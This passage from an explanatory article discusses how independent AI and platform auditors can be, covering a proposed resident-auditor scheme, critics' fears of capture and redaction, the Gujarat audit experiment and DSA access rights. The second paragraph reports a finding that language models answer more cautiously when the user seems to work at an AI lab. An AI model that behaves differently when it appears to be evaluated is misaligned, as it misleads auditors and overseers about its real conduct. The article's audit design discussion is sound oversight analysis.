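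But Chiodo opposes the proposal. He expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who also runs a consultancy, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that Anthropic would keep to this rule, since she expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. A moderation company could use the same exception to withhold its classifier's threshold, arguing that spammers would exploit it, and readers could not then interpret the error rates.

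An auditor's closeness to the company can also distort the evidence. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that language models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user seems to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, although the effects were small on average. An auditor of a language model that moderates posts should therefore send at least some test posts through ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from the company's testing environment.

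The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence that auditors can be independent without losing expertise. The same firms, with the same certified staff, reported more accurately when the plants no longer hired them. They also kept their access, because the law required plants to submit to an audit whoever paid for it. The DSA gives auditors a similar right of access, so the Commission could take over hiring and payment without reducing what auditors are entitled to see.

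Still, a right to documents doesn't guarantee cooperation. FTI had that right at X but could not get enough evidence about how the company handled reports of illegal content. Auditors also depend more on a platform's help than on a factory's, because a moderation system with dozens of classifiers is harder for a newcomer to measure than emissions from a factory's chimney.

Changing who hires and pays auditors would therefore only modestly reduce what they can learn, while keeping them at a distance from the company's staff would reduce it more. As a compromise, a resident team could collect the evidence and a separate team with no ties to the company's employees could decide what it shows. That would take more qualified people, who are already scarce.
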